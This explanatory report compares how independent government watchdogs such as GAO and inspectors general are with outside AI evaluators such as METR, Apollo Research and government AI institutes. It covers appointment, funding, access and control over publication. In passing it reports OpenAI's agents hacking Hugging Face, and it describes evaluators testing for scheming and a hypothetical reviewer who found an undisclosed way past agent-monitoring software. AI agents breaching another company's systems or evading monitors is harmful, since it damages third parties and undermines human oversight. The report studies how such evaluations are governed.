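# Sources of independence for overseers of secret work: government watchdogs and AI evaluators compared

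## Who oversees secret work, and what they depend on

Governments keep weapons programmes and intelligence operations secret, and companies do the same with unreleased products. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems use new models internally before the public hears of them. An overseer is a person or organisation outside a secret programme that may examine it and report on it. Some overseers are officials with legal powers, and others are small private organisations that a company has agreed to let in.

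Many people can check an institution that works in the open. A reporter can read a city's contracts, a rival can take a product apart, and an injured customer can sue. Secrecy shuts out nearly all of these people, and the few who are let in have to catch what the others would have caught.

Secrecy also makes those few overseers hard to check. If an overseer publishes a two-page summary that reports no serious fault, the programme may be sound, or the overseer may have missed a fault or found one and left it out. Readers cannot tell which, because the documents that would show it are secret. Sometimes the public cannot even read the terms on which an overseer works. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models in August 2026 and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not released it in September.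 But the public can often find out how much an overseer stands to lose by reporting bad news, which is why arguments about oversight often become arguments about independence.

### State secrets and company secrets

State classification is based on public law. In the United States, the President sets the rules by executive order, and officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do to national security. To read it, a person must have a security clearance and need to know the particular material. The government grants clearances after a background investigation and can revoke them. Someone who leaks can lose their clearance and the career that depends on it, and can go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917 and related statutes.

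Company confidentiality rests mostly on private law. Companies ask visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they learn. Trade-secret law also lets a company sue people who wrongly disclose valuable information that it has taken reasonable steps to protect. Stealing trade secrets can be a crime, but the usual remedies are damages and court orders. For an outside reviewer, the more likely penalty is that the company stops inviting them in.

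The two kinds of secrecy also differ in who can grant access. A legislature can give its own auditors an access right, meaning a legal power to obtain records or entry without the examined party's consent. A company's managers decide when to grant access and to whom, unless a law compels them to grant it.

### Government watchdogs

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Kaiser's background paper *GAO* (2007) traces the office to a 1921 law that moved the auditors from the Treasury to the legislative branch to make them independent of the departments they audited. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. GAO has broad reach, but less over the most secret work. Kaiser notes that the Central Intelligence Agency regards itself as exempt from GAO's audits.

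An inspector general is a watchdog inside one federal agency who reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 set up the modern system. By design, inspectors general work in the same building as the people they examine, so they may hear of trouble early, but the agency's head supervises them. The Act therefore forbids agency heads to stop an audit or investigation, with exceptions for some national security matters.

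### AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit funded by donations. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research, a British organisation, is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose, and that it would have investors and a separate arm to build monitoring products (Apollo Research, 2026).

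Governments have evaluators too. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests new models before their release. Although it is a government body, it has no more right of access than METR has. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to unreleased models. That could change under a clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, which ministers had tabled by October, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

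The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials also said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the same story fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the AI industry. A public evaluator may therefore face pressure from both the company it tests and the government it belongs to.

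### METR's statement that it was not an auditor

GAO is undisputedly an auditor, but METR has rejected that label. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post online by May 2024, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything, or to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". The confusion came from its early work on GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, and on Claude, the model of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. METR called this work informal pilots and research collaborations. An NDA covered all of it, so METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a decision to release a model. The testers' access was also too limited, since they could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on a chosen task, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting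 misses) and never had the final version that OpenAI released.

Much of that has since changed. METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. It first did this in February and March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers), and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that the companies had no right to approve the public report. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. In the same year, METR staff began embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with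 access to its systems, staff and documents.

The terms used to describe the work changed as the work did. In December 2026 METR used the phrases "independent assessment" and "independent investigation" on its home page, the second for its inquiry into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) used a stronger term than METR's in a letter of 9 September, which asked OpenAI whether it had restricted information for the "independent audit" by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

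The 2026 arrangements still depend on the AI companies' consent. METR described its exercise with the four companies as "not designed to provide robust accountability", and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people who had examined the Hugging Face breach had done so at OpenAI's discretion. So METR has gained considerable independence in what it writes, but none in whether it gets access.

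### Four questions about independence

Independence is the degree to which the party under examination cannot punish, withhold resources from, exclude or silence the overseer. It is narrower than competence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition. They require that evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and communicate their findings without undue influence, and that they have the technical means to run and repeat tests and the institutional continuity to keep going. Adan and colleagues stress that an evaluator can meet some of these requirements without meeting others. For example, it may be free to publish but rely on equipment that someone else can withdraw. Four questions help identify where the examined party has power over the overseer.

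An overseer's independence depends partly on who can appoint or dismiss them. For an official, the relevant safeguard is removal protection, a legal limit on who may dismiss the official and on what grounds. An AI company can't dismiss METR's president, but it can pick a different evaluator next time. This creates a selection effect, a bias that arises because the examined party chooses who reviews it, when, and on what. A set of reviews can therefore lean towards the companies even if every reviewer is completely candid.

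Taking money from the examined party can compromise an overseer's independence. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any fee that depends on the result. Help in kind can also create dependence. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. Adan and colleagues classify resources by who controls them. They treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can take them back.

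An overseer's access may depend on more than the party it examines. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. It had not published anything unwelcome before losing access, and there was no law it could invoke to get it back.

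The examined party may influence what the public gets to read. It may be able to veto the whole report, or only to redact it, which means removing information before publication. Even if it can do neither, it may receive an early copy, with time to argue.

Strength in one source of independence does not make up for weakness in another. An overseer with a secure job and a full budget has nothing to report without access to the files, and one who sees every file is of little use to the public if the report is never published.

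### Why a finding may be missing from a report

The last of those questions is harder for outsiders to answer than it looks, because an overseer may leave something out for any of several unrelated reasons.

Dana, an invented reviewer, spends three weeks inside an AI company testing the software that monitors its agents for misbehaviour. Four things she learned do not appear in her public report. She had described a trick that got past the software every time, but the company struck out the paragraph before publication, which is an imposed redaction. She had seen the release date of an unannounced model, but she had a duty of confidentiality under her NDA and never put the date in a draft. She suspected that the software did worse on long tasks than on short ones, but she had tried only four long tasks, so ordinary scientific caution led her to drop the point until somebody could test it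 properly. She also had emails, already cleared by the company for publication, in which managers discussed the fault in spring and put off the repair. She believed this story, could prove it and was free to print it, but she cut it because she wanted the company to invite her back.

Only Dana's handling of the emails is self-censorship, which means leaving out or softening a finding one believes and is free to publish, for fear of the consequences. One way to tell it from the other cases is to ask what she would have done if the company had no power over her. She would have reported the managers' delay but still left out her hunch about long tasks.

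Real cases are less clear-cut. Dana might have told herself that the emails could be read another way, and so demanded stronger proof than she did for findings that flattered the company. Being more cautious only when the news is bad is a form of self-censorship. It can happen without anyone making a threat, and the person doing it may not notice. Adan and colleagues cite work by Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, on researchers who depend on companies' infrastructure and feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access.

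Confidentiality duties can also cover more than a reader would guess. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to base any comment on an AI company on public information only. They may say that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communications they should not say that no company has anything close to being able to do some task. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something counts as a slip, because it reveals information by exclusion. Such rules keep some true and important judgements from the public even when overseers are willing to speak. Redactions can instead lead readers to overestimate outside restrictions, because the overseer sometimes makes them itself. Apollo removes sensitive material from its own publications, partly because it thinks some of its research could be dangerous if misused.

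The table gives short answers to the four questions for five overseers, as things stood in late 2026.

| Overseer | Who can appoint or dismiss? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | President and Senate appoint; joint resolution of Congress removes | Congress | Statute, with intelligence exceptions | GAO, within classification rules |
| Inspector general | President or agency head, depending on the agency | Congress, usually within the agency's budget | Statute, with national security exceptions | Inspector general, within classification rules |
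| METR | Its own board | Donors, plus free model use from companies | The company, by agreement | METR, after company redactions |
| Apollo Research | Its own board | Clients, investors and philanthropists | The company, by agreement | Apollo, within its contracts |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK government | The company, by agreement | The institute, within government policy and company agreements |

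## Appointment, fixed terms and dismissal

The Comptroller General is harder to dismiss than almost anyone else who examines the US government. Most of the rules that protect the position are in section 703 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, and they cover an appointment from the first list of candidates to the last day in office. No law sets similar rules for private AI evaluators, but AI companies make choices about them that have some of the same effects as hiring and firing.

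### How a Comptroller General gets the job

When the post falls vacant, ten members of Congress form a commission. They are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of one oversight committee in each chamber. The commission recommends at least three people to the President, who may ask for more names. The President then nominates someone, and the Senate confirms or rejects the nominee by simple majority.

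Congress added the commission in 1980. Before then, the President could choose who would audit his own administration without hearing from Congress first, subject only to the Senate's vote. *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*, a guide for journalists by the National Taxpayers Union and Project on Government Oversight, explains that the commission makes each party look for candidates the other can accept, which should filter out ideological ones. Because the commission must recommend at least three names, Congress can't hand the President a single candidate. Senate confirmation adds a public hearing, where senators can question the nominee about conflicts of interest.

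Section 703 does not require the President to choose from the commission's list, or even to wait for it. In the 1980 version, the commission submitted names to the President "for consideration", a phrase that Congress dropped as surplus when it restated the law in 1982. The section also sets no deadline, makes nobody responsible for convening the commission, and imposes no penalty if it never meets. The journalists' guide describes nomination from the list as a step in the process, which is historically accurate but not required by the text. Courts might strike down a binding list anyway, because the Constitution gives the President the power to nominate.

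Three presidents went through the process before 2026, and it ran smoothly only once. In 1981 the commission voted to recommend eight people to Ronald Reagan, who picked one of them, Charles Bowsher. When Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the members argued for months and then sent Bill Clinton separate Republican and Democratic lists. Clinton chose David Walker, and the Senate confirmed him more than two years after Bowsher had left. According to *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026), Walker was on both parties' lists and on Clinton's own. The journalists' guide places him on the Republican list. In both accounts, Clinton chose someone the Republicans wanted.

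Walker resigned in March 2008. The commission interviewed about 20 candidates over the next two years and split again. Its Democrats sent Barack Obama a list that included a person Republicans considered too partisan. Obama passed over that person and nominated Gene Dodaro, a career GAO official who had been running the office since Walker left. Both times the commission split, the President acted roughly as if it had agreed.

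### One term of fifteen years

A Comptroller General serves for 15 years and cannot be reappointed. That is longer than any president can serve, since nobody can be elected to more than two four-year terms. Many presidents therefore never fill the post. Reagan, Clinton and Obama each appointed a Comptroller General, but neither President Bush did.

The ban on reappointment matters as much as the length of the term. An official who hopes for a second term has an incentive to please whoever will decide on it, especially as the first term nears its end. A Comptroller General in the fourteenth year has no such incentive. In 1988 Congress removed a smaller source of uncertainty by abolishing compulsory retirement at 70.

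The office is less well protected when it is vacant. If there is no deputy either, the GAO officer designated by the last Comptroller General becomes acting head, as Dodaro did when Walker left. The President cannot appoint a temporary head, because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets presidents do so at many executive agencies, excludes GAO. But an acting head has no 15-year term, and may be a candidate for the permanent job while auditing the administration that will fill it.

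### Removal, and the price GAO paid for it

Congress can remove a Comptroller General only by impeachment or by joint resolution. Impeachment takes a majority of the House and a two-thirds vote to convict in the Senate. A joint resolution requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and can be used only for permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The original 1921 law allowed removal "for no other cause and in no other manner", a phrase Congress dropped as redundant in 1982. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

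The joint resolution was a compromise. In 1920 Congress passed a bill that let it dismiss the Comptroller General by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. Woodrow Wilson vetoed it because he thought the Constitution did not allow Congress to exclude the President from a removal. The version that Warren Harding signed the next year required a joint resolution. A President cannot dismiss a Comptroller General under this law but can veto a dismissal by Congress, which then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

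The Supreme Court worked out the consequences in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). In 1985 Congress had passed a law, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, that set a falling ceiling for the federal deficit. If the forecast deficit was too high, the Comptroller General reviewed the estimates of two budget offices and reported how much to cut from each programme. The President then had to order exactly those cuts. Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, challenged it.

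Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, reasoned that an official has to care about the opinion of whoever can remove him, which for the Comptroller General was Congress. He thought the grounds for removal, such as "inefficiency" and "neglect of duty", were broad enough to cover almost any failure to do what Congress wanted. Deciding on spending cuts that the President must carry out is executing the law, and the Constitution does not allow Congress to execute the laws it passes. Congress therefore could not give that job to an official it could remove.

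Seven of the nine justices voted against the arrangement, although two of them did not rely on the removal power. Byron White, in dissent, considered the danger imaginary because Congress needed either the President's agreement or two-thirds of both chambers to remove the Comptroller General, and had never used the power in 65 years. Harry Blackmun, also dissenting, would have struck out the removal clause and left the Comptroller General in charge of the cuts. White's argument about the likelihood of removal was stronger than the majority's, but the majority's rule still governs GAO.

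GAO can therefore audit, investigate, give opinions on the law and go to court in some disputes, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. In September 2026, it found that President Trump had illegally cancelled $810 million of spending without Congress's approval. The administration has dismissed such opinions, arguing that an office in the legislative branch has no authority over the executive. The legal status that protects GAO from the President also denies it power over his agencies.

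### Inspectors general and the dismissals of January 2025

Inspectors general sit inside the executive branch, and the President can dismiss those he appoints. Most have no fixed term. Congress has tried to slow dismissals by making the President explain them. The Comptroller General, who appoints GAO's own inspector general, must send both houses of Congress the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal at least 30 days beforehand (31 U.S.C. § 705). Congress placed a similar duty on the President in 2022.

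Notice gives Congress a month to hold a hearing, ask what the inspector general was working on, or embarrass the White House into changing its mind, but it gives nobody a veto. In September 2019, Michael Atkinson, inspector general for the intelligence agencies, told the intelligence committees of Congress that a whistleblower's complaint existed. The complaint concerned President Trump's dealings with Ukraine and led to his first impeachment. In April 2020, Trump notified Congress that he was dismissing Atkinson, saying he had lost confidence in him, and publicly criticized how Atkinson had handled the complaint.

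On 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. Congress had received neither the 30 days' notice nor case-specific reasons. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including those of the Defense and State departments.

Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled in September 2025 that the President had broken the law by dismissing eight inspectors general without proper notice. But she declined to reinstate them, reasoning that the President could give notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again. By skipping the notice, the administration had removed them a month sooner than the law allowed. The ruling shows that a duty to explain dismissals gives overseers little protection when there is no effective remedy for breaching it.

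### *Trump v. Slaughter* and removal protection elsewhere

Congress could try to give inspectors general the kind of protection it gave members of independent commissions. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds. Lower courts relied on the 1935 decision to order her reinstatement.

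In September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the dismissal to take effect while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, and heard argument that December. The government asked the justices to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, arguing that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it. Slaughter answered that Congress had set up commissions with protected members for more than a century, and that some decisions are better made a step removed from politics. The justices also considered whether a court may order a dismissed official reinstated.

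If the government's theory of executive power is right, Congress cannot protect inspectors general by limiting the grounds for dismissal in their statute, at least when they wield significant executive power. Congress might still argue that an official who only investigates and reports does not wield such power. If courts cannot reinstate officials, a watchdog who is unlawfully dismissed can claim only back pay, which does nothing for the investigation they were running.

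The Comptroller General's position has a different legal basis, so it does not depend on how far the Court goes on commissions. Three of the grounds for removing a Comptroller General also apply to trade commissioners, but Congress holds the power to remove a Comptroller General, and *Bowsher* treats the office as an arm of Congress for that reason. The President has no claim to dismiss an official who executes no laws. GAO would be vulnerable to such a claim only if Congress gave it executive tasks again, or if a court decided that some of its present work counts as executive.

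### The Ueland nomination

None of those rules covers what happens if a President and his party in the Senate bypass the commission, as they did in November 2026. Dodaro's term had ended on 29 December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown had been acting Comptroller General since then. There was no sign that the commission had met.

The process began to move eight days after Democrats won control of the next Senate in the midterm elections. On the afternoon of Wednesday 11 November, a federal holiday, Republican staff of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked some Democratic offices for names. Democratic aides told Krawzak that the deadline was eight o'clock the next morning. On Thursday the committee's chairman, Rand Paul, announced a hearing for a week later on more than a dozen nominees, and named all of them except the nominee for Comptroller General. The White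 House had meanwhile sent GAO its candidate's ethics paperwork. The Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026) treats that as evidence that the White House chose its candidate before commission members could suggest anyone.

Trump nominated Eric Ueland to head GAO on Monday 16 November. Ueland was deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that controls how agencies spend. He had spent most of his earlier career in the Senate, including as staff director of the Budget Committee and chief of staff to a majority leader. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, called it unprecedented to nominate a top OMB official for the post. GAO had repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had approved, and OMB was at the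 centre of those disputes. Ueland's boss, OMB director Russ Vought, had called GAO "hyper partisan" and, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026), had argued that it should not exist.

Paul defended the process by saying that Democrats had known about the vacancy "for months and months and months" and could still send in a list. He pointed out that under Obama each party had submitted its own. That is true, but the earlier commission had met, advertised the post and interviewed candidates over two years before it split. Congressman Steny Hoyer's *Hoyer Statement on Republican Efforts to Bypass GAO Comptroller Selection Process* (2026) accused the President of circumventing the law. Walker, who had held the office, had warned before the nomination that bypassing the commission would damage the new head's credibility and GAO's effectiveness.

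The departure from practice is clearer than any violation of the law. The section provides for a commission whenever the post is vacant and a list of at least three names, but Congress produced neither. Its leaders share the blame for that, since nobody needed the White House's permission to call a meeting in the ten months before November. The nomination is probably valid, because the President has the constitutional power to make it and the section does not make the list a condition.

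At the hearing on 19 November, Ueland told senators that he was not there "as a plant". *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026) reported that he promised to oversee the administration he had helped to run, and said he had hardly discussed his interest in the job with Vought. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, had sent him GAO's decisions on withheld money before the hearing. Ueland acknowledged that he had not read them because he did not want to "prejudge" them, and said he had not been involved in many of the matters they covered. The Project On Government Oversight took "many" to imply that he had been involved in some, and objected that he would be moving from an office that made the decisions to the one that judges whether they were legal.

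No Republican on the committee raised such concerns at the hearing, according to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Dems Slam GOP & GAO Nom* (2026). A handful of Republican senators outside the committee had publicly questioned Ueland's nomination, including John Curtis of Utah, who worried that it was too partisan. Curtis changed his mind within a week, after Ueland gave him commitments to uphold GAO's independence, and said he would use his own oversight powers to hold Ueland to them. It is unclear how effective those powers would be. A senator can call a Comptroller General to a hearing, but breaking a promise to Curtis is not itself one of the five grounds for removal. It would count only if two-thirds of Congress, or the President, agreed to call it neglect or malfeasance.

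Thom Tillis of North Carolina was harder to win over. Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026) reports that he doubted Ueland could withstand pressure from "the people that put him there". Tillis announced that he would keep the nomination out of a package of nominees that the Senate planned to vote on together. By 2 December he was emphasising a different objection. Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026) reports that he insisted the problem was how the White House had made its choice, not Ueland himself.

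The committee approved Ueland on 1 December 2026 by eight votes to seven, along party lines. Republican leaders then left him out of the package. On 4 December Tillis refused to let the nomination be fast-tracked, so Republican leaders had to decide whether to spend some of the Senate's few remaining days on Ueland alone. Tillis complained that nobody had consulted Democrats about an office that both parties need to trust. One senator's objection cannot defeat a nominee whom a majority supports, but it can use up the time available for a vote.

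If the Senate adjourns without voting, its rules return the nomination to the President. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will chair the committee from January, plans in that case to look for someone both parties can support. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader, has committed his party to a bipartisan process (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). The commission may therefore still matter, because the next Senate could refuse to confirm anyone who has not gone through it. Tillis, whose objections did most to slow the process, was about to retire from the Senate. A senator who is not running again has little to fear from the White House, so for a few weeks he had something like the freedom that a 15-year term gives a Comptroller General.

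### A long term protects whoever holds it

Lindgrensavage (2026) pointed out in *A Senate committee just advanced Russ Vought's deputy to be budget watchdog* that Ueland's term would run until 2041. Four presidential elections fall within that period. If the Senate confirmed him in December and his opponents took control of the chamber in January, they could not dismiss him for having worked at OMB, because none of the grounds for removal covers that. A joint resolution to remove him would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and impeachment would need two-thirds of the Senate to convict. The rules that stop a President from removing a hostile auditor would also protect a President's ally in the job from Congress.

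Tenure could also make Ueland more independent of Vought and Trump, since he would need nothing more from them once confirmed. Officials sometimes disappoint the people who appointed them, and a job that nobody can take away makes that easier. Judged by the administration's power over him, Ueland would start out about as independent as Dodaro did.

The critics' main fear, however, is that he would find in the administration's favour without any pressure, because they think he agrees with it about how far it may go in withholding money. No law on dismissal can prevent that. Such agreement can only be detected before the appointment, when somebody other than the examined party looks at the candidates, and the White House and Senate Republicans left the commission out of that stage. A long term prolongs the effects of a bad choice, so it makes independent selection more important.

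### What stands in for tenure at AI evaluators

No AI company can do to METR what the White House tried to do at GAO. OpenAI, for example, cannot put one of its vice-presidents in charge of METR or dismiss METR's staff, who hold no public office. But the company does decide whether they get the next piece of work.

An AI company chooses its own evaluator. No commission draws up a list of candidates, and nobody outside the company has to approve the choice. A company that expects trouble from one group's methods can invite a group that tests for something else, and can still say accurately that outsiders examined its model. It can therefore get a friendly overseer more easily than a President can, because it only has to send an invitation, while Trump had to make a nomination and get it through a hearing and a Senate vote, all in public.

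The company also decides how long the work lasts. An evaluator can ask for more time, but it cannot continue once the company closes its account. The company can also withdraw early, as any of the four companies in METR's 2026 review could have done. A company can remove an evaluator just by letting the agreement expire, whereas section 703 requires Congress to give notice, allow a hearing, name a ground and vote on the record before it can remove a Comptroller General.

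The two arrangements differ most on renewal. A Comptroller General never faces it, while an evaluator whose agreement with a company came up every three months would face it 60 times in 15 years. The evaluator would be aware of this even if nobody at the company mentioned it. An unwelcome finding in one round might be followed by a shorter visit, a narrower question or no further contact, and the evaluator would struggle to prove that the finding was the reason. Companies may also change reviewers for innocent reasons, such as wanting fresh methods or lacking the staff to host them.

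Several things limit this power. METR works with a number of companies and takes no money from them, so losing one would hurt its research more than its finances. Apollo Research has paying clients, so losing a large one would directly reduce its income. Few organisations have the skill to test the most capable models, and a company that dropped a well-known one just after a harsh report would raise suspicions about its motive if people noticed. They might not notice, however. Under METR's confidentiality rules, staff are not supposed to confirm even a lack of access, so an evaluator that a company had quietly stopped inviting might not be free to say so.

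AI evaluators face an objection similar to the one that Ueland would be judging his old office. Much of the expertise needed to test AI models comes from working at the companies that build them. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Staff can also move the other way, and a mid-career evaluator may one day want a job at a company whose model they are testing. GAO's heads have usually come to the post late in their careers, and a 15-year term leaves them little need to think about their next employer. AI evaluators do not have to answer questions about past or future jobs at a public hearing, so their own conflict-of-interest policies have to address those jobs.

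### Who appoints the heads of the government institutes

Staff at government AI evaluators have public salaries and, unlike those at private evaluators, do not depend on any company for a job. But ministers and cabinet secretaries created these bodies by administrative decision and gave their leaders neither a fixed term nor protection from removal.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a taskforce chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, whom the government chose in 2023 without needing a parliamentary committee's approval. Most of those who run the institute day to day are civil servants. A 2010 law requires the civil service to recruit on merit, and general employment law protects its members from unfair dismissal, so a minister cannot easily sack an official for one awkward result. But this protects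 a person's employment, not their particular post. Ministers can still move the director elsewhere or change what the institute is for. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the first director of the American institute in February 2024, and the Senate had no vote on the appointment. Kelly left a year later, soon after the change of administration. Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, and it has since been renamed CAISSI. ABC News reported that it had no permanent head in November 2026. GAO had no permanent head that month either, but the law lets its departing head choose who stands in and prevents the President from replacing that person with a temporary head of his own. At CAISSI, the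 administration decides who is in charge and for how long.

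## Who pays the overseer

Congress gave GAO $811.9 million for the 2026 financial year. Congress is also GAO's client. At least 95 per cent of the office's resources go to work that members of Congress request or that Congress has required by law, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), the acting Comptroller General's testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

The agencies that GAO audits have little control over this money. The President must pass GAO's budget request on to Congress unchanged, and GAO, not OMB, decides how to spread its spending over the year. GAO did have about $91 million of other income in 2026, including rent, training fees and reimbursements for audits. Government corporations, for example, reimburse GAO for auditing their accounts. But the law requires them to pay, and the appropriation from Congress is almost nine times as large as all this other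 income.

### Attempts in the House to cut GAO

House Republicans have tried twice in two years to cut GAO's appropriation. In June 2025 they proposed $415.4 million for 2026, which was $396.5 million less than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). A subcommittee approved this 48 per cent cut by six votes to four. MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget Democrats Cry Foul* reports that Democrats on the panel blamed White House anger over GAO's investigations into withheld spending. Congress did not enact the cut and kept GAO's appropriation flat.

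In spring 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, to give GAO $611.9 million for 2027, Roll Call reported. That would be a cut of about a quarter. *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026), a letter from the Project On Government Oversight, warned that GAO would have to shed 1,000 employees. The bill would also stop GAO from suing under the 1974 law on impoundment (a President's withholding of money that Congress has approved) unless Congress specifically authorised the suit. GAO has brought only one such case, against Gerald Ford's administration, but the clause would remove the threat of another just when GAO was accusing the White House of illegal impoundment.

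Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's appropriations committee, published a very different draft in November. It offers GAO the $860 million it had asked for and has no clause about lawsuits, according to *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026). Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December, and Congress may extend it instead of choosing between the two figures.

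Even with the larger budget of $860 million, Brown expected GAO to support 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2 per cent fewer than at the end of the 2024 financial year. GAO's appropriation has not risen since 2024, while salaries and health insurance have cost more each year and its other income has fallen. Congress can therefore reduce auditing without voting for a cut, by keeping the appropriation flat for a few years.

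After Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, they cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years. They had complained for years that GAO favoured the Democrats, who had run the House for four decades. President Bill Clinton was a Democrat, so the new majority had no obvious reason to shield his administration from auditors. A public budget shifts an overseer's dependence to the legislature, which may want to protect a President of its own party or may simply distrust the auditor.

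Depending on Congress for funding is less dangerous than depending on the audited agency, because both chambers must agree on the funding and their votes are public. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House in 2025 and 2026, and GAO still kept its funding for 2026.

### Inspectors general and their council

Congress pays for inspectors general too, but the executive branch has more chances to interfere with their money. In a large department, the inspector general usually has a separate appropriation, so the department's head cannot quietly spend it on something else. If the President's budget request would seriously hamper an inspector general's work, the inspector general can say so in a comment sent to Congress with the budget. Some smaller offices have no separate appropriation. GAO's own inspector general had 17 posts and $4.9 million in 2026, all within GAO's budget.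 The office wants budget authority like that of more than 50 other inspectors general.

Steady funding does not guarantee a working office. *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver* (Bogardus, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the inspectors general for energy, the interior and the environment were set to keep roughly level funding for the year. But the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department shrank by 19 per cent between the end of 2024 and the summer of 2026. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) attributes that figure to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. Dismissals and resignations probably explain part of the decline.

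The administration used money more directly against the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). This small agency trains inspectors general's staff, recommends candidates for vacant posts, handles complaints against inspectors general and hosts many of their websites. Congress had designed the council's finances to survive a political fight. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* set out a budget of $22.5 million, only $1.85 million of it directly from Congress. Most of the rest came from contributions by 72 inspector general offices. This money goes into a fund that does not expire at the end of the year, so the council could in principle keep working through a government shutdown.

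The design's one weak point was that an executive agency cannot spend money, even money already in its account, until OMB releases it in a step called apportionment. On 26 September 2025, days before the new financial year, OMB told the council that it would release nothing. The fund then held at least $27 million, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and two other watchdog organisations filed in court.

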